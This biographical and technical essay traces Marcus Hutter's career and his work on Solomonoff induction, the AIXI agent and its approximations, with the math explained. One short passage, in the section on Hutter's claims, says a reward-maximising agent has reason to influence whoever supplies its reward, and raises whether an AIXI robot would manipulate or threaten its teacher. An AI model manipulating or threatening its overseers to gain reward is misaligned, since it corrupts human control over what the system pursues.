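# Marcus Hutter: career and main works, from particle physics in Munich to DeepMind

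## Munich, 1967–2000: computer science, particle physics and medical software

Marcus Hutter, born in Munich on 14 April 1967, is a computer scientist best known for AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that would act optimally in any computable environment. He first described the model in 2000, and has since held research posts in Switzerland and Australia and worked at Google DeepMind in London and the non-profit AIXI Labs. Before 2000, he spent thirteen years in Munich as a student, a particle physicist and a developer of medical software.

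### Two goals and two subjects

In *Research Projects of Marcus Hutter*, on his website, Hutter names two goals he has pursued since his early youth. They are a physical "theory of everything", from which the known laws of physics would follow, and artificial intelligence. The first took him into physics and the second into computer science, and he says this drive "explains" (his quotation marks) most of his CV. In *HomePage of Marcus Hutter*, he describes the common thread as an attraction to fundamental problems between science and philosophy that somebody might solve within his lifetime.

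That is an account in hindsight, but the dates fit it, because he studied both subjects at once. The dates come from the CV at the back of his doctoral thesis, *Instantonen in der QCD* (1995). He began computer science at the Technical University of Munich in November 1987, with mathematics as his minor and artificial intelligence, neural networks and genetic algorithms as his special field. He added physics there in November 1989. On 26 May 1992 he took his Diplom in computer science, a German degree at master's level. That November, while still studying physics, he started a doctorate in theoretical particle physics at the Ludwig Maximilian University (LMU). In the thesis acknowledgements he thanks his supervisor, Harald Fritzsch, for taking on a "Quereinsteiger", someone who comes in from another field.

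Hutter's homepage places his physics BSc at LMU, but his thesis CV and the Lifeboat Foundation's *Professor Marcus Hutter*, a secondary biography, both place his physics studies at the Technical University. The CV deserves more weight because he wrote it at the time, for a university that was examining him. The "BSc" is probably a translation of the Vordiplom, the intermediate examination, because German universities did not yet offer bachelor's degrees. That would also explain why the Lifeboat Foundation dates it to 1990, only a year after he took up physics.

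Hutter submitted his doctoral thesis on 17 October 1995 and took the oral examination on 9 February 1996, so the degree dates from 1996. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Marcus Hutter* page gives that year, but the foundation gives 1995.

### Student programs

Hutter's first publication was a computer program, CPC-Giga-CAD. It was listed first in the contents of Happy Computer's *7. Schneider Sonderheft* (1987), a magazine issue for owners of the Schneider CPC home computer. The program let users draw and construct three-dimensional objects on an 8-bit machine. Hutter wrote it in assembler, the language closest to the processor's own instructions, and the article filled 52 pages. He says it is one of only two serious CAD programs for 8-bit computers.

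His student work in artificial intelligence started in 1990 with a practical project on reinforcement learning at the Technical University, under Gerhard Weiß. In reinforcement learning, a learner acts, observes what happens and receives a numerical reward, sometimes long after the action that earned it. It must find the behaviour that collects the most reward over time.

In *A Reinforcement Learning Hebb Net*, Hutter (1990) noted that people can learn from correct answers, from observation alone and from reward, but he saw no sign that neurons treat these kinds of feedback differently. He considered the Hebb rule, which strengthens the connection between neurons that are active together, the only learning mechanism with a biological basis. He reasoned that if the brain is a network that uses this rule, such networks must be able to learn from reward. He built some and found that they could,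 at least on simple tasks and when the designer had chosen a suitable pattern of connections beforehand. The result left open where such a pattern would come from.

His diploma thesis, *Implementierung eines Klassifizierungssystems* (1991), again involves reward. A classifier system, devised by the American computer scientist John Holland, is a large set of if-then rules that run in parallel and pass messages to one another. A teacher scores the system's behaviour. A credit-assignment procedure divides the score among the rules that contributed, and a genetic algorithm produces new rules from the successful ones. By 1991 there were so many variants in the literature that nobody could say which worked best. Hutter wrote a C program that implemented the most important ones so that researchers could compare them directly.

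The thesis also contains what he describes as the first proof that two common ways of choosing parents in a genetic algorithm are equivalent. Ranking selection sorts the candidates by quality and gives each a chance of reproducing that depends only on its rank. Tournament selection draws a few candidates at random and keeps the best. For example, with ten candidates and two independent draws, the best candidate has a 19% chance of winning, the second best 17%, and so on down to 1% for the worst. The chances fall in equal steps with rank, so this tournament is a form of ranking selection that doesn't require sorting the candidates.

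### The instanton thesis

Hutter's doctorate was on quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of the strong interaction, which binds quarks into protons, neutrons and other hadrons. Gluons carry this force, much as photons carry the electromagnetic force.

The equation of QCD is compact but extremely hard to solve. Physicists usually treat such theories by perturbation, starting from a field that is zero everywhere and adding corrections in rising powers of the coupling, the number that measures how strong the force is. In QCD the coupling grows with distance. Hutter (1995), in *Instantons in QCD*, his English translation of the thesis, writes that the method works only up to about 0.2 femtometres, which is much less than the radius of a proton. It therefore cannot be used to calculate the masses of hadrons.

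Instantons make it possible to go beyond ordinary perturbation theory. The form of quantum theory Hutter used involves a sum over all possible configurations of the field, each with the weight $e^{-S}$, where $S$ is a quantity called the action. Configurations near a minimum of $S$ therefore dominate the sum. He illustrates this with a river running between steep mountains, where nearly the whole integral comes from the valley floor. Ordinary perturbation theory covers only the surroundings of a single minimum, the zero field. In 1975 physicists found other minima, called instantons. Each is a lump of gluon field with a limited extent in all four dimensions, including time. One can picture it as an event in which the field tunnels from one vacuum state to another, or as a kind of particle in four-dimensional space.

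The instanton liquid model describes empty space as containing instantons that repel one another. The simpler model, a thin gas of independent instantons, is inconsistent because the calculation yields infinitely many large ones, making the gas too dense to be thin. In the narrow version of the liquid model that Hutter used, all instantons have the same radius, about a third of a femtometre, and there is roughly one for every four-dimensional cube with sides of one femtometre. Nobody had derived these assumptions from QCD. Hutter wrote that the model's success in matching measurements was essentially its only justification so far, and he called a proof of its correctness the most urgent theoretical problem left.

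Others had already extracted hadron masses from the model by computer simulation. Hutter extended the pencil-and-paper methods, mainly by including the effect of quarks that appear and vanish in the vacuum. His formulas gave the masses of five light mesons (particles made of a quark and an antiquark) to within about 10% of the measured values. He used a separate argument to calculate the mass of a sixth, the eta-prime, which earlier approximations had trouble explaining. The journal version, which *BibTeX of Marcus Hutter* lists under 1996, gives 884 ± 116 MeV; the measured mass is about 958 MeV. He also found that gluons, which have no mass in the basic equation, behave at low momentum as if they had a mass of 480 MeV.

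Other parts went less well. Hutter calculated quantities that bear on how the proton gets its spin, but he did not solve the spin puzzle. The model also cannot explain confinement, the fact that quarks never appear alone. In one chapter he dropped the liquid model and derived a relation between QCD's basic energy scale and the quark condensate, a measure of how densely quark–antiquark pairs fill the vacuum. The relation fits the data, but the instantons that dominate the calculation are about four times as large as the liquid model assumes. He pointed out this discrepancy but did not resolve it.

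His favourite among his physics papers, written with his LMU colleague Andreas Blumhofer, was published in 1997. Matter particles come in three generations, each much heavier than the last, and the standard theory takes the masses as given. Hutter and Blumhofer's model produces mass ratios of about $e^{\pi}$ (23) and $e^{2\pi}$ (535) without large numbers being put in by hand. They called it a toy model, and its ratios do not closely match those of the electron, muon and tau. The muon has about 207 times the mass of the electron, and the tau about 17 times that of the muon.

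### BrainLAB

In 1996 Hutter left physics for a full-time job at BrainLAB, a medical technology company, where he stayed until 2000. The Lifeboat Foundation describes him as a software developer and project leader there. Hutter describes the work as numerical programming for surgery and radiotherapy. He worked on a neuronavigation system, which shows surgeons the position of their instruments on a scan of the patient's brain, and on a planning system for brachytherapy, in which doctors place radiation sources in or next to a tumour.

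He also wrote a dose algorithm for radiotherapy with beams whose intensity varies across their width. It predicted how much radiation each point in the body would absorb, using a pencil-beam method, which divides the broad beam into many narrow ones, calculates the dose from each and adds the results. Another of his programs, a volume renderer, turned stacks of scan data into three-dimensional pictures in real time.

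Very little of this work was published, which Hutter attributes to tight schedules and the company's nondisclosure policy. The exception is a method for sharpening two- and three-dimensional images and smoothing their jagged edges, which he patented in Europe and the United States. *Complete SiteMap of Marcus Hutter' HomePage* lists the patents under 2001. The main evidence for the rest is his own short list, from which an outsider cannot judge how good the algorithms were.

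### The 1999 paper on prediction

Hutter returned to artificial intelligence with *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, dated December 1999. He gave a Munich postal address and a BrainLAB e-mail account in the paper, so he wrote it while still in industry. It appeared in the *Journal of Computer and System Sciences* in 2001. The paper is about induction, which here means predicting what comes next in a sequence from its start, and about how often a good method will get it wrong.

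The theory begins with the universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity ($K$) of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that makes this machine output the data. In a 2020 interview on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, Hutter compared it to the smallest self-extracting archive. A string of a million ones has low complexity because the short program "print 1 a million times" produces it. A million coin flips almost always have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list of results can produce it. No algorithm can compute $K$ in general. $K$ also depends on which universal machine is used, but changing machines shifts it by at most a constant, the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other.

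He gave another counterintuitive example, a library of every possible 500-page book. It contains almost no information, because a short program can generate it. A few shelves of real books selected from that library contain much more, because a program has to specify which books they are.

In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff turned the same idea into a method of prediction. Solomonoff induction weighs every program consistent with the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. In symbols, the weight of a binary string $x$ is

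$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $U$ is the universal machine, $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, and the star means that anything may follow $x$ in the output. A 10-bit program adds about a thousandth to the sum, and a 20-bit program about a millionth. $M(x)$ is also the probability that the machine's output starts with $x$ if its program is a sequence of coin flips. To predict the next bit, one compares $M(x0)$ with $M(x1)$. After a hundred 1s, the short program that prints 1s forever outweighs any program that switches to 0s, so the predicted next bit is 1. The method also works on random data. Given the results of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, it comes to predict heads with a probability of about 60%.

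How fast does it learn? Suppose that the data come from a source $\mu$ whose probabilities a program can compute, and let $K(\mu)$ be the length of the shortest such program. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the squared differences between the predicted and the true probabilities, added up over the whole infinite sequence, have an expected total of at most

$$\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

apart from a constant that depends on the machine. For a source that takes 100 bits to describe, that is about 35. The predictions can therefore be off by 0.1 or more on an expected 3,500 occasions at most, however long the sequence runs.

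The mixture of programs includes the true source with a weight of about $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so the probability it gives to the data is always at least about $2^{-K(\mu)}$ times the true probability. The logarithm of the ratio between the true probability and the mixture's is therefore at most about $K(\mu)\ln 2$. Each inaccurate prediction adds, on average, at least twice its squared error to this logarithm, which limits the total expected squared error.

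Solomonoff's bound left a gap, and this is where Hutter's own result comes in. Small differences in probability can have a finite sum of squares and still add up to infinitely many wrong guesses, so the bound did not rule out a source on which an informed predictor, one who knows $\mu$, errs a finite number of times while Solomonoff's errs for ever. Hutter proved that this cannot happen. If the informed predictor expects $E$ errors, then the expected number for Solomonoff's method differs from $E$ by less than

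$$H + \sqrt{2EH}$$

where $H$ is at most about $K(\mu)\ln 2$, or 69 for the 100-bit source. When the source involves no chance, $E$ is zero and Solomonoff's method makes fewer than about 70 mistakes in all. When the informed predictor makes 10,000 errors, ignorance of the source costs at most some 1,250 more, and at a million errors the excess is down to about 1%.

These figures apply to predictors that guess at random in proportion to their probabilities, which causes avoidable errors. If a coin has a 90% chance of landing heads, guessing heads 90% of the time is wrong in 18% of cases, while always guessing heads is wrong in only 10%. Hutter therefore also studied the version that always picks the more likely bit. He showed that no other method can beat it by more than a term that grows with the square root of the number of errors.

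Nobody can compute $M$ exactly, only approximate it from below with ever more computation, and the guarantees hold only if some program describes the source. In the 2020 interview Hutter said he believes that Solomonoff's theory essentially solves the philosophical problem of induction. But the theorems assume that the world follows computable rules, so they do not answer a sceptic who asks why it should. A narrower restriction is that the predictor's guesses cannot affect what comes next. Hutter removed this restriction next, with AIXI.

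## IDSIA, 2000–2006: AIXI and the first book

Hutter returned to full-time research in 2000 at the Istituto Dalle Molle di Studi sull'Intelligenza Artificiale (IDSIA), a non-profit institute for artificial intelligence in Manno, near Lugano in Switzerland. An article that Hutter reproduces in *Marcus Hutter in the Press* describes it as a joint institute of two local universities. He joined the group of Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist who wanted to build programs that improve how they learn. In *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, Schmidhuber (2026) traces that interest to his 1987 diploma thesis. Hutter had already written a theory of learning in any computable environment, which suited the group well.

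### Who devised AIXI, and when

In April 2000 Hutter put online a 62-page report he wrote alone, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. The title page gives a Munich address, Bayerstr. 21, and does not mention IDSIA. The report already contains the full AIXI model, including a version with limited computing time. A shorter account, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (2000), has an IDSIA address and is dated 16 December, so he had moved there by then.

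In both papers he called the model AIξ, after the Greek letter xi, his symbol for the weighting of possible environments. By January 2003, in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, he was spelling it AIXI.

According to the Lifeboat Foundation's biography of him, Hutter developed and published AIXI in 2002 with Schmidhuber and Shane Legg, who was later his doctoral student. The date is wrong by two years, and the early papers don't support the claim that Schmidhuber and Legg were co-developers. The reference list of Schmidhuber's 2002 paper *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* names Hutter as the sole author of two closely related works. Legg, writing with Hutter in 2007, called AIXI "Hutter's universal optimal learning agent". The year 2002 may come from Hutter's paper on the model's optimality, which acknowledges a Swiss National Science Foundation grant held by Schmidhuber.

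Schmidhuber therefore led the group and held the grant that paid for some of the later work, but he did not devise the model. Hutter's publication list includes work he wrote with Schmidhuber and Alexey Chernov on how many errors Solomonoff's prediction method can still make once it has seen the start of a sequence.

### The formula

AIXI extends Solomonoff induction from predicting to acting. Time runs in cycles. In cycle $k$ the agent takes an action $a_k$, then receives an observation $o_k$ and a numerical reward $r_k$. The reward can be rare, for example +1 for winning a game of chess, −1 for losing it and 0 at every other moment. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the simplest version in one line:

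$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. Each $q$ is a program that could be the environment. The universal machine $U$ runs it with the agent's actions as input, and it outputs observations and rewards. The last sum runs over every program that would produce exactly one complete history, made up of the real past and one possible future. As in Solomonoff induction, a program of length $\ell(q)$ contributes $2^{-\ell(q)}$. Programs that contradict the real past contribute nothing, and AIXI learns by eliminating them.

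The square brackets contain the total reward in the imagined future up to the horizon, the last cycle $m$. The $\sum$ and $\max$ operators alternate, with each $\sum$ averaging over what the environment might do next and each $\max$ picking the best action given what the agent would know by then. A chess program looks ahead in a similar way, alternating between its own best move and the opponent's. AIXI takes the first action of the best plan, observes the result and calculates again.

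Suppose that one cycle is left and only two programs fit the past, one of 3 bits and one of 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which normalize to probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Action A gives a reward of 1 if the first program is the true environment and 0 if the second is. Action B gives 0 under the first and 3 under the second. The expected reward is 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B, so AIXI chooses A. If B's reward under the second program rises to 5, its expected reward becomes 1.0 and AIXI chooses B, even though the second program is probably false.

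A longer horizon can make it worth giving up immediate reward for information. Suppose A gives a reward of 1 under both programs, while B still gives 0 under the first and 3 under the second. With one cycle left, AIXI chooses A, because its expected reward is 1 and B's is 0.6. With three cycles left, choosing A every time gives 3. Trying B first reveals which program is true. If it is the first, the agent switches to A and ends with 2, and if it is the second, it stays with B and ends with 9. The average is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 9 = 3.4, so AIXI now tries B first, without needing a separate rule for when to explore.

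Someone still has to choose the horizon $m$, and in December 2000 Hutter called this the only significant arbitrariness in the model. An infinite horizon is a problem because an immortal agent can postpone earning its reward forever without penalty. His suggestions included a finite but enormous horizon of $2^{2^{16}}$, a number with almost 20,000 digits, and a horizon that grows with the agent's age, since people of 40 rarely plan more than about 40 years ahead. He considered the choice of universal machine minor, but work on universal priors in 2015 called that into question.

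### What Hutter claimed for it

On his homepage, Hutter describes his books as developing the "first sound and complete theory" of super-intelligent machines. He uses both adjectives in a narrower sense than they may suggest. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, he explains that "complete" means the formula specifies every part of the agent, and "sound" means it contains no contradiction.

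*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes AIXI more modestly. With unlimited computing power, perfect chess would be trivial because a computer could try every line of play. Driving a car would still be hard because nobody has stated the problem precisely. Hutter offered AIXI as a way to state it. Even if one rejects the stronger claims about AIXI, this is a contribution because researchers can ask exact questions about an exactly defined agent.

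AIXI's formula does not specify what the agent is rewarded for. Hutter assumed that humans would give the rewards and so decide what counts as good or bad. But an agent that maximises reward has a reason to influence whoever supplies it. Hutter's 2012 list of questions about a robot with an AIXI "brain" included whether it would manipulate or threaten its teacher.

### What he proved in 2002

In 2000 Hutter argued that AIXI was optimal, but he had not proved it and wrote only that he "expected" it to be universally optimal. He could show that its predictions converge to the true probabilities along the history that actually happens. But a choice between actions also depends on what would have happened after the actions not taken, and the theorem gave no guarantee about those predictions.

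In 2002, Hutter presented *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* at a learning-theory conference. The paper contains two theorems about any agent that, like AIXI, maximises its average reward over a weighted class of environments.

The first theorem is that such an agent is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment of the class and better in at least one. A rival that did so would have a higher weighted average, because every weight is positive, but the original agent's average is already the highest possible. Hutter also showed that a rival that gains in some environments must lose at least as much, after weighting, in others.

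This is a weak kind of optimality, and Hutter himself called it a necessary condition. The proof works for any positive weights, including absurd ones, so it gives no reason to prefer short programs.

The second theorem is stronger but has a condition. An agent is self-optimising if its average reward per cycle eventually approaches that of an agent that knew the environment from the start. Hutter proved that if some agent is self-optimising in every environment of a class, the agent that maximises the weighted average is too. He applied the result to ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action, and the agent can always recover from a mistake.

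The condition can fail when mistakes are permanent. For example, one world might have two doors, one leading to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever, while a second world has the doors swapped. No agent can choose correctly in both worlds on its first try. Short programs describe both worlds, so the class of all computable environments, for which Hutter designed AIXI, does not meet the condition. The theorem covers versions of the agent for classes of environments where mistakes are easier to recover from.

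### AIXItl, the computable version

The most obvious objection to AIXI is that no computer can run it. An algorithm can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but nobody can tell when it has settled. In the April 2000 report, Hutter answered this objection with a computable version of the agent, later called AIXItl. It competes with every program that is at most $l$ bits long and takes at most $t$ steps per cycle.

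The basic idea is to run all these programs and use the best answer, but it is hard to recognise which answer is best. Hutter required each program to output an action together with an estimate of the future reward it would earn. Choosing the highest estimate would favour programs that overestimate, so AIXItl first searches through all proofs up to a chosen length and keeps only the programs for which it finds a proof that they never overestimate. In each cycle it then runs the remaining programs, stops any that exceed $t$ steps, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

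AIXItl is at least as good as any program within the size and speed limits, in the sense that it can always justify an estimate at least as high. If a program within those limits behaved as intelligently as a human and its estimates were provably reliable, AIXItl would match it by this standard.

AIXItl needs about $t \cdot 2^l$ steps per cycle. For programs of only 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, the factor $2^l$ is about $10^{301}$. AIXItl also needs a one-off search for proofs, which Hutter expected to take more computation than all the cycles in any realistic lifetime. He saw gaps in the guarantee as well. A program might act well but be unable to justify its actions with a provable estimate. And because AIXItl can switch programs in every cycle, each program must be able to continue what another began, which is difficult in the middle of a chess game.

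So AIXItl answers the objection only in principle. In 2012 Hutter described it as "still computationally intractable". An approximation of AIXI that could learn simple games came later, during his years in Australia.

### The fastest algorithm for every problem

At IDSIA Hutter turned a closely related idea into a result about computing in general. In *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002) he described a single algorithm that solves any precisely specified problem almost as fast as the best program for it. Its starting point is any program $p^*$ that solves the problem, however slowly, or an exact specification. Let $p$ be any faster program, provided that somebody could prove both that it gives the same answers and that it finishes within a time $t_p(x)$ on input $x$. Hutter's algorithm then takes at most

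$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p\cdot \mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

steps. The middle term is the time needed to work out the time limit itself, multiplied by a constant, and for many practical problems it grows much more slowly than the first. The constants $d_p$ and $c_p$ do not depend on the input. Nobody needs to know $p$ or the proofs in advance.

The algorithm runs three processes at once. The first gets 10% of the computing time and goes through all proofs in order, listing every program proved to be correct and to run within a time limit. The second, also with 10%, calculates those limits for the given input. The third uses the remaining 80% to run whichever program currently has the lowest limit. It restarts with twice as many steps each time, so that it never spends too long on a slow program before a better one turns up. The restarts multiply the running time by at most four, and using only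 80% of the computing time raises that factor to five.

Hutter's example was multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices. The school method takes about $2n^3$ steps, and the time for a faster known method grows as $n^{2.81}$. Nobody knew whether any method needed only about $n^2 \log n$ steps. If such a method exists and its correctness and speed can be proved, Hutter's algorithm already matches it to within a factor of five on large enough matrices.

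"Large enough" can mean impractically large, because the constant $c_p$ doubles with each bit in the length of the proof. A proof of 1,000 bits already makes it larger than $10^{300}$ steps. Hutter called the constants "tremendous" and used them to show that ignoring constants, as computer scientists customarily do when they compare algorithms, can make an algorithm that is useless in practice look almost unbeatable. An earlier method of the same kind, Levin search, runs all programs in parallel and checks their answers. It multiplies the running time by a huge factor on every input, whereas Hutter's algorithm adds a huge constant. Later work, including *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017), took up the idea of searching proofs instead of programs.

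Schmidhuber's group also worked on making universal search practical. His Optimal Ordered Problem Solver of 2002 learned to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle for any number of disks. Hutter later called the solver the first practical implementation of universal search.

### The Habilitation and the book

In 2003 Hutter completed his Habilitation, the qualification beyond a doctorate that German professors traditionally needed, at the Technical University of Munich. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists its title as *Optimal Sequential Decisions Based on Algorithmic Probability* and his adviser as Wilfried Brauer. Hutter taught algorithmic information theory and machine learning at the university as an honorary lecturer in 2003 and 2004.

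The title became, almost unchanged, the subtitle of his first book on the theory, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Springer published the hardcover on 12 October 2004 with a 2005 copyright date, so both years appear in citations. At 300 pages, the book was his longest treatment of AIXI, after versions of 2, 12 and 60 pages.

In an early review, *Universal artificial intelligence* (2005), the reviewer concluded that Hutter had succeeded, as far as they could check, and that the question was settled for a mathematician but not for a pragmatist. This was generous about the mathematics, because Hutter's projects page lists "in which sense is AIXI universally optimal" among the key open problems.

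### Shane Legg and the measure of intelligence

Shane Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand, wrote his doctoral thesis at IDSIA under Hutter and finished it in 2008. Some of their joint work returned to the topic of Hutter's diploma thesis, how to choose parents in a genetic algorithm. The usual methods favour the best candidates, so the population can fill up with near-copies of one mediocre solution. Hutter's alternative preserves variety by favouring candidates whose level of quality, high or low, is rare in the population. Hutter reported that first experiments showed an advantage on many hard problems, including finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities.

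Their best-known work is a definition of intelligence that applies to any agent, human or machine. They collected some 70 existing definitions and looked for what the main ones had in common. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, summed it up in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their formula for the intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is

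$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu\in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, so simpler environments get more weight.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions were rewarded after each observation gets a higher score, because it gains a little reward in almost every environment. It fails where it has to give up a small reward now for a larger one in the next cycle, so a program that looks two cycles ahead scores higher still.

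Legg and Hutter justified giving simple environments more weight by appealing to Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the data. People asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces those four numbers but continues with 58, which would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. They argued that if tests of human intelligence reward a preference for simplicity, a general measure should too.

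*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The ranking of agents depends on how the environments are weighted. An agent that excels in a few complicated environments could rank above the table-based program if those environments counted for more.

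AIXI gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, but this is not independent evidence of its intelligence, because they derived the measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built to match AIXI's equations. The measure also shares AIXI's practical defect of being incomputable, since it depends on Kolmogorov complexity, $K$.

Legg co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), which lists DeepMind as Legg's affiliation, Legg and Veness set out to turn the definition into a test that a computer could run.

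## Australian National University, 2006–2019: research group, awards and the Hutter Prize

Hutter left IDSIA in 2006 for Canberra, where he became an associate professor at the Australian National University (ANU) and a senior researcher at NICTA, Australia's national research centre for information technology. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, he spent a sabbatical at ETH Zürich in 2011, became a full professor the same year, and was associate director of research in ANU's computer science school from 2014 to 2016. During his years at ANU, he and his collaborators built the first approximation of AIXI that an ordinary computer could run. He and his students also found that his optimality theorems for AIXI meant much less than they had seemed to.

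### An AIXI that runs

Joel Veness, a doctoral student at the University of New South Wales, led the work on approximating AIXI. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), Veness, Ng and colleagues replaced the sum over all programs and the exhaustive search through possible futures, the two parts of AIXI that no computer can carry out.

Context tree weighting, a method from data compression, takes the place of the sum over programs. The agent writes every observation and reward as bits and predicts them one at a time. Its basic model is a prediction suffix tree, which looks back over the latest bits until it reaches a leaf, where it finds a probability that the next bit is 1. In the paper's example, every history ending in 10 leads to a probability of 0.3. The agent learns these probabilities by counting. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones in the same context, it puts the chance of another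 1 at

$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}$$

so three 1s and no 0s give 0.875.

Nobody knows in advance how many past bits the tree should use, so the method averages the predictions of every tree up to a fixed depth. It gives simpler trees more weight, much as Solomonoff induction gives more weight to shorter programs. The number of trees is enormous, but they share branches. At each node the method splits the weight equally between stopping there and using one more past bit, so it can calculate the exact average by updating a single path for each new bit. The method uses the agent's own actions as context but does not predict them.

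Planning is the other obstacle. In noughts and crosses, with nine possible actions, 19,683 possible observations and a horizon of nine cycles, computing AIXI's alternating sums and maximums would take more than $10^{47}$ steps. Monte Carlo tree search samples possible futures instead of listing them all. Each simulation starts from the present and follows a branching record of the futures sampled so far. At each choice, it favours actions with a high average reward, plus a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. At the edge of the record, it adds a new node, plays random actions up to the horizon, and uses the total reward to update the averages along its path. The context trees supply the environment's responses. After at least a few hundred simulations, the agent takes the action with the highest average reward.

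The team tested the agent on nine small problems without telling it any rules. In noughts and crosses, it had to learn from a 3-point penalty that it could not play on an occupied square. The agent matched or beat two rival general-purpose learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ, in every comparison the team ran, and with enough experience it came close to optimal play. That took 5,000 cycles in a four-cell maze, 500,000 in noughts and crosses against an opponent who moved at random, and 5 million in a poker game with three cards.

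The largest problem was a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{60}$ possible states, in which the agent could see only its immediate surroundings. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. It also sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors.

These problems tested learning more than planning. When Veness and colleagues replaced the tree search with a much cruder method that compares only the options for the next action, the scores hardly changed in most games. The clear exception was a game in which the agent must listen for a tiger while seated, stand up, then open the safer of two doors. The average reward in that game fell from 3.97 to −0.97.

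The approximation also gave up much of AIXI's generality. It could learn only regularities that showed up in a limited number of recent bits (at most 96 in these tests), and the team didn't expect it to cope with real images or sound. It also couldn't look far enough ahead to recognise when exploring would help, so the designers made it try random actions as well. DeepMind's 2015 programs, which learned Atari games from the screen, used neural networks instead, although Veness, Legg and David Silver, another author of the AIXI approximation, all worked on them.

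Later work developed parts of the approach separately. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023), which Hutter wrote with Laurent Orseau and Levi Lelis, uses context models from data compression to guide a search that solves sliding-tile puzzles in a fraction of a second. *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, also from 2023, defines an agent that learns to predict its own actions instead of planning exhaustively, and proves that the agent's behaviour converges to AIXI's.

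### Bad priors

Hutter and Jan Leike, then his doctoral student, proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that a bad choice of universal machine can matter a great deal for AIXI. Hutter had expected it to matter little, as with Solomonoff's prediction method, where a bad choice adds only a limited number of errors.

Leike and Hutter's main example is the "dogmatic" prior, which can be built around any computable way of behaving, such as always pressing the left of two buttons. For that behavior, the imagined world is ordinary as long as the agent presses left, but once it presses right, it never receives another reward. This universal prior puts most of its weight on that world and only a small share, about $\varepsilon$, on the usual mixture of all computable worlds.

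An AIXI with this prior presses left. Doing so never produces evidence against the punishing world, because that world and the usual mixture make identical predictions until the agent presses right. Pressing right brings no reward in the punishing world, so its expected value is always less than $\varepsilon$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, the agent keeps pressing left for as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so, even if the right button would give a reward of 1 every time.

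The same trick can make AIXI predict only every third bit of a sequence correctly, which is worse than random guessing. The trick fails if the agent maximizes only the next reward, because a threat about the future then does not affect its actions.

Such priors are difficult to exclude as contrived because it is hard to say what makes them so. Hutter's 2005 book had suggested accepting only universal machines that a standard reference machine can imitate with a short program, and one could also require the reverse. A dogmatic machine can meet both requirements if its dogma is simple. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, it needs only seven extra bits to imitate the reference machine, and the reference machine can imitate it with a short program. Someone would also still have to choose the reference machine.

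Leike and Hutter's other main result in the paper was that every agent, even one that does nothing, is Pareto optimal if the environments include all computable ones. Hutter had proved this property for AIXI in 2002. An agent is Pareto optimal if no rival does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. A rival that does better somewhere must act differently from the agent after some history. One can then write a program for an environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent's action comes next and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse than the agent in that environment, so it does not dominate the agent.

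The 2002 theorem is still correct, but it gives no reason to prefer AIXI. AIXI has the highest possible intelligence on Legg and Hutter's measure only if the measure and the agent use the same universal machine. If their machines are badly matched, AIXI can score close to the minimum. Hutter's self-optimising theorem never covered the class of all computable environments. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a "relative theory", with no remaining nontrivial optimality property that is independent of the chosen machine. AIXI still learns to predict the results of the actions it actually takes.

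### Exploration as the remedy

The dogmatic agent fails because it never tries the other button. An agent that values early rewards more than late ones has to start collecting them before it has explored enough to correct its prior. Tor Lattimore, another of Hutter's doctoral students, had already proposed a remedy in his 2013 thesis. His agent, BayesExp, follows AIXI's approach but sometimes switches to learning as much as it can. Over time, its average shortfall from optimal behaviour approaches zero, whichever universal machine it uses.

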